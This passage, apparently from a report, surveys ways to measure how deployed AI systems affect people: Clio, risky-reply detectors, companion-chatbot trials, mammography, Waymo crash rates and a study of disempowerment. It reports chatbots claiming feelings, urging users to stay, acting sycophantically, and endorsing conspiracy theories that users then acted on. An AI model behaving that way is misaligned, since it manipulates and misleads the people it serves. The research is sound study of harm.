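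Clio discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from this kind of output, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of too small a group. A model reads sample conversations from each remaining group and writes a title and summary. A model then checks the summaries, and Clio deletes any group whose summary still contains private details. Clio arranges the remaining groups, which can number in the thousands, into a hierarchy. An analyst can start with a few dozen broad subjects and work down, and might find a group about stopping blood pressure tablets without having searched for one.

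To test the sorting, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations in several languages on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is a good result, but the conversations were written to fit a topic, while real ones change subject and contain jokes. The team warns that the model can miss sarcasm and misread slang. The test also covered only the topic of a conversation, which is probably easier to recognise than whether it harmed anyone.

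Anthropic has used Clio to look for problems that its staff could not list in advance. It ran Clio after giving Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, and also in the months before that year's US elections. The election runs found many harmless uses and some accounts producing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules forbid. In another case, Clio grouped requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were part of a coordinated spam operation. For such safety work, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size, and authorised staff can trace the results to particular accounts.

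Clio also revealed errors in Anthropic's existing safety classifiers, which had flagged Dungeons & Dragons combat statistics as harmful and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. These discoveries concern misuse and faulty filters more than effects on people's lives, but they show that counting can start from the data and reveal a problem that nobody had defined beforehand.

Clio would still have missed the phone shops, because shop owners had no reason to discuss extortion with a chatbot. It covers only what people type and what Claude replies, and it is poorly suited to finding a single very serious case. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge these limits and recommend using it alongside surveys, qualitative studies and assessments of real-world impact.

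### A quarter of a million conversations

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study published in November, uses results from Clio to study how people work with Claude. The researchers decided what to ask, and Anthropic ran Clio on a random sample of 249,834 conversations from 25 April to 9 May 2026. The researchers received results for 891 groups of conversations, described by 17 facets, but did not see the conversations.

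For one facet, a model rated the stakes of each task based on whether the user could undo it, who would see the result and how much damage an error could do. Among conversations that involved a task, it rated 44% as "consequential" and another 12% as "high stakes". In legal and financial guidance, about 24% were high stakes. Users seemed to take more care with higher-stakes tasks. The share who used Claude's output without changing it fell from 21% for the most trivial tasks to 13% for the most serious, and the average conversation grew from 6.5 turns to 12.4.

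People led the work in 72% of conversations, with Claude assisting. Friction arose in 49.7% of them, often through failures on both sides, and users tried to recover from it in 78.7% of those cases.

The study indicates where serious harm is possible, so it would make sense for assessors to look closely at areas such as legal and financial guidance. But the study cannot show whether anyone signed a bad contract, and the researchers point out that users may edit Claude's output after the session ends.

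The labels are also less certain than the size of the sample suggests. For each facet, Shao and colleagues compared a model's labels with their own on ten conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. At first, the labels agreed only 56% of the time. The team then rewrote the model's instructions until its labels matched theirs on all ten. Instructions tuned to ten conversations may still fail on others, so a fresh set would have been a better test. Comparisons between subjects, such as law and homework, are probably more reliable than the percentages themselves, as long as the model makes similar mistakes in each subject.

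The study covers 15 days, so it is a periodic assessment done with a monitoring tool. Anthropic could turn it into continuous monitoring by running the same 17 facets every month. The company would then see, for instance, whether users become less careful with high-stakes tasks as they get used to Claude.

### Detecting risky replies

Psychological harm is harder to label than a topic. A chatbot that tells users it missed them may amuse one person and deepen another's isolation. The effect may build up over many conversations and depends on circumstances that the company cannot see. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues therefore detect eight behaviours in the chatbot's replies that could plausibly lead to harm, and do not try to detect the harm itself (*Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Microsoft, November 2026).

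In four of the behaviours, the chatbot claims that it is conscious, has lived a human life, has a body or feels emotions. The other four concern its relationship with the user. The chatbot may ask the user to stay for the chatbot's sake, present itself as better than human company, promise to always agree with the user, or help the user invade someone else's privacy.

Scoring only the chatbot's replies has practical advantages. The replies are already in the company's records, and the developer can change how the chatbot behaves but not how lonely its users are. It also reduces the need to examine what users have written. The team warns that a flagged reply is not evidence that a particular user has come to harm.

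Labelled examples of these behaviours are scarce, so the researchers made their own. They used software to generate prompts and longer scenarios designed to provoke each behaviour, and collected 47,062 usable replies from several chatbots. An LLM judge checked each reply for all eight behaviours, voting three times on each. Even with these prompts, only 2.7% of the labels were positive. One person then labelled a selection of 2,959 cases using the same criteria and agreed with the judge on 92.4% of them.

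Asking an LLM judge to check every reply for eight behaviours takes a lot of computing power. The researchers therefore used a cascade, in which a simple classifier that needs much less computing power screens the replies first. They set the classifier to pick out too many cases rather than too few, so that it would catch at least 90% of true cases in the tuning data. The judge checks only the cases the classifier picks out, and the system flags a behaviour only if both detect it. The table compares the cascade with each part used alone, on replies that a person had labelled.

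| System | Precision | Recall | Reduction in judge calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.76 | 0.74 | 100% |
| LLM judge alone | 0.80 | 0.78 | None |
| Cascade | 0.86 | 0.76 | 73% |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are true cases, and recall is the share of true cases that the system finds. If the test data contained 100 true cases, the cascade would find about 76 and wrongly flag about 12 other items. The cascade reduces judge calls more when the behaviours are rare. On 10,066 replies from WildChat, it made 97.1% fewer judge calls than checking every reply would, although a larger share of the flags may be false alarms in these ordinary conversations.

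The test was small, with roughly 190 replies labeled by one person. All the systems did worst on claims of emotion, which are hard to distinguish from politeness. Akpinar and colleagues also tried the system on conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot whose users often engage in role-play. The judge alone flagged 26.7% of replies as claims to have a body, mostly because of stage directions, in which the chatbot narrates its own actions. It is debatable whether "hugs you" in the middle of a story counts as such a claim, and the training data had excluded role-play. The WildChat results are also puzzling, because the cascade flagged 1.5% of replies and the judge alone flagged 0.4%, even though the cascade is supposed to flag only what the judge also flags.

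Imperfect recall matters less for a trend than for a total. In the earlier example, bad advice about medicines rises from 30 conversations a day to 60. A detector that finds 76% of cases would count about 23 and then 46, so the company would still see the number double. This works only if the detector's error rates stay the same. OpenAI warns that its future figures may not be comparable with past ones, because it keeps refining its definitions and tools.

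Repeated flags may also mean more than single ones. The Microsoft team applied the cascade to 705 conversations from a study of people whose chats with AI showed behaviours linked to delusions. After a reply that encouraged attachment, the next reply was about seven times as likely as an average one to do the same. Part of this may reflect differences between users, since someone who wants a romance will keep steering the chatbot towards one. The researchers do not claim that such runs predict harm. They say testing this would require following users over time and measuring their well-being separately.

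### Outcomes, complaints and surveys

A company or regulator can continuously collect more than usage data. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) distinguishes between data on where models are in use, how people use particular applications, and impacts and incidents. It recommends connecting all three so that investigators can link an incident to the use of a particular system. Ziosi and colleagues note that a NIST profile on generative AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models both call for monitoring after release, but that companies disclose little of what they collect.

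Outcome records, such as exam results, hospital admissions, loan repayments and crash reports, come closest to human impact. In the case of the man with high blood pressure, a pharmacy's records could show that he had stopped collecting his tablets, and his clinic's records could show the effect. But such records often arrive late, and the organisation that holds them may not know he consulted a chatbot. One paper that Rao and colleagues reviewed describes the confirmed answers needed to check a deployed system as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

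Complaints and incident reports let people describe a harm that nobody has defined. A woman who learns that a chatbot led her husband to stop his treatment can report it, even if she never used the chatbot herself. But she has to know that she can, and think it worth the trouble. Participants in the NIST workshops complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. A rise in reports may therefore reflect publicity, even where regulators use statistical methods to spot unusual increases. Each public database of AI incidents also has its own criteria. Some harms never look like incidents, because they affect each of thousands of people only slightly.

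Repeated short surveys can gather information that conversations with an AI system don't contain. Anthropic launched one in April 2026 and linked the answers of about 9,700 people to samples of their recent use of Claude. It found that people early in their careers were the most worried about losing their jobs, while those who delegated the most to Claude were the most optimistic about their work. The second finding required both usage data and survey answers.

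However, the respondents do not represent the public. About 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of employed people in the US. Anthropic also excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period, which would remove people who had tried Claude, had a bad experience and left. Pop-up surveys have a different bias. One participant in the NIST workshops expected that people would ignore them or that only unhappy users would reply.

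### Counting what is easy to log

A common objection to continuous measurement is that companies start with whatever their software already records. Participants in the NIST workshops called this the streetlight effect, after the joke about a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. A small study from before ChatGPT offers some evidence of this. Shergadwala and colleagues interviewed 13 people who worked with deployed machine learning models and asked what they needed to monitor. All 13 mentioned the model's performance and changes in its data, but only five stressed fairness, bias or keeping track of model versions. Newer tools have the same problem. Akpinar and colleagues say they chose their eight behaviours partly because a detector can recognise them in a single reply, so their method could miss a chatbot that shows none of them but takes up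 all of a lonely person's evenings.

Participants also mentioned Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop working once people are under pressure to improve their scores on it. A developer could lower its chatbot's attachment figure by training it to stop saying "I missed you", while users remained just as dependent.

Advocates can reply that the list of indicators need not come from the logs. In Basir's scheme, designers start with values such as fairness and autonomy and must find an indicator for each, so a missing indicator is easy to notice. This helps, but designers can still choose an indicator because it is easy to log. Basir measures autonomy as the share of decisions that received meaningful human review and sets a minimum of 0.8 in a hospital example. Suppose the software logs a nurse's approval on 850 of 1,000 decisions, for a score of 0.85. If the nurse approved 500 of them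 without looking, the true score is 0.35. Someone would have to watch or talk to the nurse to find this out, because the logged clicks don't show whether the nurse reviewed each decision.

The Microsoft team offers a better reply by separating the choice of what to measure from measuring it. They say the choice can draw on documented incidents, expert knowledge, the law and research with the people affected. On this view, interviews could identify the harms, and monitoring could then show how common each one is and whether it is growing. In Myanmar, for example, Facebook could have taken the search for copied text that BSR's interviewees had suggested and run it daily.

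## The case for combining the two with controlled studies

Some researchers hold a third view, that monitoring and interviews should be combined with controlled studies. Monitoring can show that something has changed, and interviews can suggest why, but finding out whether an AI system caused the change requires comparing people who used it with similar people who did not, or who used a different version. For example, if Facebook had searched for copied text every day, it would have known how far a rumour was spreading in Myanmar, but not how much its ranking algorithm contributed, since people also pass on rumours in markets and by telephone.

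### The missing comparison

Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot that has no effect on anyone's loneliness, and 200 of them are lonely. Lonely people have more reason to want company, so 60% of them become heavy users, compared with 20% of everyone else.

| | Lonely | Not lonely | Share who are lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 120 | 160 | 43% |
| Other users | 80 | 640 | 11% |

Heavy users are almost four times as likely to be lonely, although the chatbot had no effect on them. Even if it had cured 30 of the 120 lonely heavy users, 32% of heavy users would still be lonely (90 of 280), and a helpful product would look harmful. Collecting more data does not solve this, because the percentages would be the same with a million users. The company could compare heavy users only with other users who were equally lonely to begin with, but the two groups might still differ in ways it had not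 measured, such as how many had recently divorced.

Following people over time helps only partly. The year-long survey of Character.AI users in *Living with AI Companions* accounted for how well participants were doing at the start, but it measured their chatbot use and their time with other people in the same follow-up survey, so it cannot show which came first. Some participants may have turned to the chatbot after losing touch with friends.

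A randomised trial deals with the problem by assigning people at random to use the chatbot or not. The two groups should then be similar on average in loneliness, divorces and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. If they differ at the end by more than chance would explain, the chatbot is probably the cause.

People's own accounts of cause and effect can mislead too. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. Within the chatbot group, people who saw Replika as more humanlike reported more positive effects on their relationships but scored no better on a social health questionnaire.

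### Three methods applied to ChatGPT

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study published by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, combined usage data, a survey and a trial. The researchers ran 25 classifiers over more than three million conversations to look for emotional content, such as signs of loneliness or the use of pet names. They also collected 4,076 responses to a pop-up survey and could compare the survey answers with the classifier results for about 400 users.

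*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the full trial. It lasted four weeks and required participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and 981 people completed it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with a type of topic (personal, non-personal or free choice). The table gives some of the results. Each outcome is a questionnaire score on a four- or five-point scale, and a negative number means less loneliness, dependence or problematic use.

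| Comparison | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics instead of free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day (not randomised) | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

These effects are small, and the last row needs particular care because participants chose how long to use the chatbot. Those who used it longer ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. Phang and colleagues found that participants who socialised less at the start tended to use the chatbot slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), and that longer use went with a fall in socialising during the study (−0.22). Both patterns could be real, and the trial cannot separate them because it did not randomise time spent with the chatbot.

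The first two rows have a less obvious weakness. People talked to the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day on average, compared with 4.4 minutes for text, and the analysis adjusts for this difference. If a voice keeps people talking and long conversations harm them, that harm is part of the voice's effect, and the adjustment removes it. The adjustment also undoes some of the benefit of randomisation, because it compares people who used the chatbot for similar lengths of time, and someone who types to it for ten minutes may be a different sort of person from someone who talks to it for ten minutes.

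After four weeks, participants were on average slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Neither change is strong evidence about ChatGPT's effects, because every group used it. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes. More than 60% of the 2,539 people recruited did not complete the trial.

In both the usage data and the trial, a small number of people accounted for much of the emotional use. On the platform, most heavy users rarely or never triggered a given classifier, while a few triggered it in more than half of their conversations. In the trial, the people who used ChatGPT most had more emotional conversations and reported more dependence. Survey respondents who called ChatGPT a friend also triggered the classifiers more often.

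The two parts of the study gave different results for voice. In a separate sample of about 400,000 ordinary conversations, most of the classifiers fired three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But when the researchers assigned people to voice or text, they found no clear evidence that voice made people more emotional with the chatbot. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want emotional contact choose voice, much as the lonely people in the example chose heavy use. This is the best evidence in the study for combining methods, because without the trial an analyst might have concluded that voice caused the difference.

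### Later trials of companionship

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. They adjusted the model's internal activity to set this tendency at one of five levels. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one of these versions every weekday for four weeks.

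At first, participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But the difference in attachment grew over the month, with users of the warmer versions reporting more sadness when conversations ended. Moderate warmth produced the most attachment, and the typical model released in 2025 was not much less warm than that. Yet a month with a warm chatbot made no detectable difference to emotional or social health compared with a month with a cold one. A company that asked for ratings after only one conversation would have seen only the early appeal.

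The researchers also assigned some people to discuss personal and emotional matters and others to discuss politics. The emotional group ended with slightly worse emotional health than the political group, by 0.06 standard deviations. Emotional conversations could have done harm, or political ones could have done good. A second trial, in which people used the chatbot only once, suggests the political conversations did good, since the political group did better than people in that trial and the emotional group did about the same. But people were not randomly assigned between the two trials, so this explanation is tentative.

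The choice of comparison also matters in other trials. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes the university's study of 296 new students. Each day for two weeks, they texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, by about nine percent, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions after three weeks with a chatbot that tends to agree with its users.

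All these trials gave people a chatbot to use, but Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, took AI away. They recruited 625 people in the US who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations. The two-week group also saw more people in person, but there was no significant effect on mood or broader well-being.

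Usage data or interviews alone probably would not have established this. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection, so a classifier searching for signs of loneliness in them would have found little. Participants' written answers suggest how a tool for practical tasks could affect their social lives. Some had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. But 42% reported little or no change in their social lives, so the answers alone would have been weak evidence.

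The result is promising but tentative. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks may have made a special effort to see people. About 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, although a reanalysis that adjusted for this difference gave similar results. The study also excluded anyone who would not give up AI for $40 a week, and these people may depend on AI the most.

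Zhao and colleagues' finding is compatible with the trials in which a chatbot made no difference to loneliness. Ten minutes a day with Replika is a small addition to someone's life, whereas a regular user who gives up every AI assistant has to find other ways to do many things.

### An outcome that takes two years to appear

Some effects of an AI system are invisible until long after it has been used. When a radiologist misses a breast cancer on a scan, the patient's record shows her as healthy until she finds a lump or attends her next screening. Doctors call cancers found between screenings interval cancers, and no one can count them by analyzing the scans on the day.

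*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that followed women long enough to count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which AI determined whether one or two radiologists read it (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*).

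The early results looked good. ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that the AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44% and that a later analysis found a 29% increase in cancers detected. But this increase did not show that screening missed fewer dangerous cancers. Screening can find slow-growing tumours that would never have caused trouble, so an AI that was good at spotting these but poor at spotting aggressive ones could still have raised the total.

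After two years of follow-up, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the usual-screening group, according to HealthDay (2026). These rates correspond to about 82 and 93 women, and a gap of 11 could easily be chance. Some news reports still treated the 12% lower rate as a proven reduction. ecancer, for instance, wrote that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not worse than usual screening by more than a margin fixed in advance, and it did show this. RACGP also reports 27% fewer interval cancers of aggressive types in the AI group, which is reassuring but based on even fewer women.

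A hospital that adopted the AI without a trial could also have counted its interval cancers, but it would have had to compare them with those of earlier years, when different women attended and radiologists may have used older equipment.

### When a successful warning looks like a false alarm

Monitoring is particularly likely to mislead when staff act on the AI's output. Suppose a hospital tool warns nurses when a patient is likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Out of 1,000 patients, it flags 100. Without early treatment, 60 of those 100 would develop sepsis, along with 15 of the other 900. But the nurses treat the flagged patients early, which prevents 40 of the 60 cases.

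| | If staff ignored the warnings | When staff act on them |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Other patients who develop sepsis | 15 of 900 | 15 of 900 |
| Apparent precision | 60% | 20% |
| Apparent recall | 80% | 57% |

The tool is equally accurate in both columns, and in the second it has spared 40 people a dangerous illness. Yet a monitoring system that compares warnings with outcomes would count four out of five warnings as false alarms. The hospital might then switch the tool off or retrain it on the new records. The retrained tool would rate patients like those 40 as low risk and fail to flag them.

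The fall in total cases from 75 to 35 is a better sign than precision that something has worked. But other changes, such as a new hand-washing rule, can also reduce sepsis. To test whether the tool reduces sepsis, the hospital could introduce it in a few wards at a time, in random order, and compare wards that have it with wards still waiting. If sepsis did not fall, nurses could explain in interviews whether they had treated the flagged patients early or had stopped trusting the warnings.

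Similarly, if a bank refuses a loan because a lending tool predicts that the applicant will not repay, nobody learns whether the prediction was right.

### Proposals for linking the methods

In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Merlin Stein, Jamie Bernardi and Connor Dunlop call for linking incidents to usage data, and for linking what investigators learn to a particular remedy. They cite the US Food and Drug Administration, which combines population-wide data with individual doctors' observations, and can add a warning to a medicine's label or take the medicine off the market.

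The paper also lists figures that governments could request from companies, including the number of users and the amount of use by industry, region and purpose. Governments could use these to check, for example, whether many employers rely on the same few systems to screen CVs, since one biased system could then reject the same applicants for many jobs. The paper suggests that governments could infer causes by combining such data with surveys and economic statistics. This is optimistic, because regions that adopt AI quickly may already be richer or have more office jobs. A link between AI use and unemployment would therefore be as hard to interpret as the one between chatbot use and loneliness. Regional data are more useful when something close to chance decides who gets a system first.

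CIRCLE, the framework by Schwartz and colleagues, covers the whole path from people's concerns to continuous monitoring. It has six stages, and their running example is a chatbot for schools:

1. **Contextualize.** Teachers, school leaders and communities say what worries them. In the example, it is that teachers and students will defer to the chatbot instead of using their own judgement.
2. **Identify.** Evaluators define this "over-reliance" precisely enough to observe it, and design the tests.
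3. **Represent.** Teachers from different schools try the chatbot. Evaluators can also recruit people who do not use AI, so that the results do not reflect only enthusiasts.
4. **Compare.** Evaluators look for signs of over-reliance, such as how often a teacher checks an AI-written quiz before giving it to a class, and set these beside automated test results.
5. **Learn.** They discuss the findings with the people who raised the concern.
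6. **Extend.** Schools keep tracking the same signs, and what they find can restart the first stage.

Like Basir's scheme, CIRCLE starts from people's concerns rather than from whatever is easy to log, but the concerns come from teachers and communities instead of designers. It is weaker at identifying causes because its "Compare" stage does not require a group without the chatbot. Schwartz and colleagues recommend comparison groups at the design stage, but only as one option, and they illustrate the framework without testing it. If quiz scores fell in schools with the chatbot, the district would need scores from schools without it to judge whether the chatbot was responsible.

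### From an alert to an experiment

A company could connect the methods by agreeing in advance which finding triggers which step. The plan below, which uses invented numbers, applies this to the earlier monitoring system for bad advice about medicines. That system usually counts 30 cases a day and raises an alert above 46.

| Trigger | What the company does |
|---|---|
| The count exceeds 46 on two days in a row | Staff read 50 of the flagged conversations within two days, with personal details removed |
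| At least 25 of the 50 are genuine | The company restores the previous version for questions about medicines, and interviews begin within a week |
| The interviews suggest a cause that the company can change | A randomised trial of the change begins within a month |
| The trial shows a clear benefit | Everyone gets the change, and the daily count continues |
| A year passes without an alert | Interviews take place anyway, in case the company is counting the wrong thing |

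Suppose the count reaches 60 and staff confirm that most of the cases are genuine. The company restores the old version without waiting for a trial, because it already knows that the advice is dangerous. This brings the count back to 30, when it should be zero.

Interviewers then speak to several pharmacists and to 20 users who have agreed to talk about their health. Like the man with high blood pressure, many of the users say their tablets made them dizzy and they could not get an appointment with a doctor. They had already decided to stop taking the tablets and were looking for permission. This suggests that a reply that only says "see your doctor" may be safe but help them little.

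The company designs a new reply that asks about side effects and helps the user find a pharmacist who can advise without an appointment. It invites people who ask about stopping a medicine to join a study, and randomly assigns each participant the new reply or the existing one. Both replies tell the user not to stop without advice, so nobody receives a reply the company believes is dangerous. Four weeks later, the company asks participants whether they are still taking the medicine and whether they spoke to a professional.

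If 20% of people stop their tablets on their own after the standard reply, and the company hopes to reduce this to 15%, it needs about 900 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Suppose 600 people a day ask such questions, one in ten joins the study, and 60% of those answer the follow-up. That gives 36 people a day, so recruiting 1,800 takes 50 days and the whole trial about 11 weeks. Giving everyone the new reply and comparing the results with the month before would have been quicker. But if a news story about side effects had caused some of the rise and people were now forgetting it, fewer would have stopped their tablets whatever the chatbot told them.

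### Slow, narrow and sometimes unethical

Critics of trials object that the product has changed by the time a result arrives. For example, the mammography trial enrolled its first women in 2021 and reported on interval cancers in 2026. Fang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, and Kirk and colleagues used a model much smaller than the leading ones. The objection is strong when a trial tests whether one version of a chatbot is safe, but weaker when it examines a more general question, such as whether warmth increases attachment. Some trials also finish within months. Zhao and colleagues enrolled their first participants in May 2026 and published in November.

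The narrowness of controlled studies is harder to overcome. At the rate OpenAI estimates, a trial of 1,000 typical ChatGPT users would include only one or two people who show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. That is far too few to show whether a chatbot makes suicide more or less likely, and a trial may well exclude people in crisis for their own protection. For rare and severe harms, investigators have to rely more on usage data from very large numbers of people and on close study of individual cases.

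Trials of individuals can also miss effects on a whole community. When Zhao and colleagues' participants gave up AI, they turned to friends and relatives, most of whom presumably still had it. If everyone gave it up, people might be more willing to help each other, or they might be too busy with their own tasks. Researchers could study this by randomising whole schools or towns, but they would need a great many.

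The ethical objection rules out some experiments, such as assigning a depressed teenager to a chatbot that researchers expect to do harm. Phang and colleagues also argue that people should know about and agree to any experiment on their emotional well-being, although companies routinely test product changes on users without telling them. Requiring consent limits a study to volunteers, so the results may not apply to everyone else.

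Several designs avoid the worst of these problems. Researchers can take a product away instead of imposing it, as Zhao and colleagues did, or test an improvement against the version that people already use. When a company cannot give a new safety feature to everyone at once, it can choose at random who gets it first. If no experiment is acceptable, researchers can look for events that divide similar people into groups more or less by accident, such as an outage that affects one region but not its neighbour.

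Some harms can be understood without a trial. Once people in Myanmar had described the extortion by phone shop owners, Facebook did not need a control group to understand what was happening. The case for a trial is much stronger for loneliness, because it has many possible causes and a user may not know which are responsible.

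## Whether the numbers measure harm to people

Some indicators measure harm almost directly. An injury caused by a driverless car is clearly a harm, even without interviewing the person, and its cause is usually easier to trace than the cause of loneliness. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes a regularly updated comparison between its cars and human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the estimated rate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the whole distance, that is about 182 injury crashes, compared with 1,023 at the human rate.

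The comparison works because people can count injury crashes, Waymo knows how far its cars have driven, and police records provide a baseline. The mileage is essential because a growing fleet can have more crashes even if each car becomes safer. Other companies do not publish their mileage. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) counted 50 fairly serious crashes involving cars from Cruise, a former competitor, but could not calculate a rate.

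The hardest part of the comparison is setting the human baseline. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 2.49 in Los Angeles, so Waymo weights the human figures by where its own cars drive. It also leaves out freeways and adjusts for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. Without that last adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

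Comparing crash rates that use different units can distort the result. In 2022, the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo counts each of its cars that crashes, so comparing its rate with human crashes per mile would understate the human rate by about 40%.

Teoh and colleagues, supported by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), checked the comparison differently. They read the reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. By this standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an 81% reduction in injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure. The study used Waymo's mileage and only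 64 of its driverless crashes, but two methods with different weaknesses produced similar results.

Part of the reduction may be due to empty cars rather than better driving. In 31 of the 64 crashes, there was nobody inside the Waymo car to be hurt. Waymo points out that crashes in which an airbag went off also fell by 82%, and airbags work whether or not anyone is in the car. This suggests that empty cars explain only a small part of the reduction.

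The comparison does not cover freeways, and Waymo says its cars have not driven far enough for a separate comparison of deaths. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can be safer than that average without being as safe as a careful driver. Some harms do not involve crashes. The Verge Today (2026) describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and notes that such delays rarely appear in the crash data. The crash rate also does not measure the harm to taxi drivers who lose their work.

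### From a value to a number

Most effects of AI systems are harder to define than a car crash. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, argue that anyone who chooses a metric has to justify both how they interpret a broad value such as fairness and how they turn that specific interpretation into a number.

For a bank's lending tool, fairness might mean approving the same share of applicants from each group, or mistakenly approving the same share of people in each group who would not repay. Usually no tool can satisfy every such definition at once. In simulations that Buijsman and Veluwenkamp cite, equal approval rates could leave a disadvantaged group worse off, because the bank lent to people who could not afford the loans and then defaulted. Equal rates of mistaken approval avoided this. The bank could report either number accurately, so to choose between them it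 also needs to know what happened to the borrowers.

The second step can fail too. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp mention a US healthcare algorithm, in use since at least 2013, that gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally ill white patients, who therefore received more help. The algorithm used the expected cost of a patient's care to measure how ill the patient was. The health system spent less on Black patients who were just as ill, so accurate predictions of cost could still harm people.

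### A million and a half conversations with Claude

A chatbot's effect on someone's beliefs or decisions is even harder to count. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) reports an attempt to do so using 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. It defines people as disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. Transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, so the study mainly measures whether a conversation has the potential to disempower someone. The table applies the study's three kinds of disempowerment potential to the man with high blood pressure.

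| Kind of potential | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI may lead the user to a false belief | The chatbot agrees that his normal readings prove he is cured |
| Value judgement distortion | The user hands moral judgements to the AI | He asks whether his wife is wrong to nag him, and accepts the verdict |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions or actions that involve personal values | The chatbot writes an angry message to his wife, and he sends it unchanged |

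The researchers used Clio, with one Claude model to screen out irrelevant conversations and a larger one to rate the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Of the three kinds of severe potential, reality distortion was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The other two kinds each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

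The potential for disempowerment does not always lead to harm. Sharma and colleagues compare it to a doctor's control over a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about the illness. The doctor could use this control to disempower the patient, but a good doctor does not. Similarly, someone who asks Claude to plan a difficult conversation may get a plan that suits them perfectly. The Microsoft detector for risky replies also measures the potential for harm rather than whether harm occurred.

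The team also searched for signs that harm had occurred, such as regret or action based on a false belief. They found these signs for reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and for action distortion in 0.018%, but found none for value judgements. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me". Others ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators after Claude endorsed their theories, and most of these users still believed the theories.

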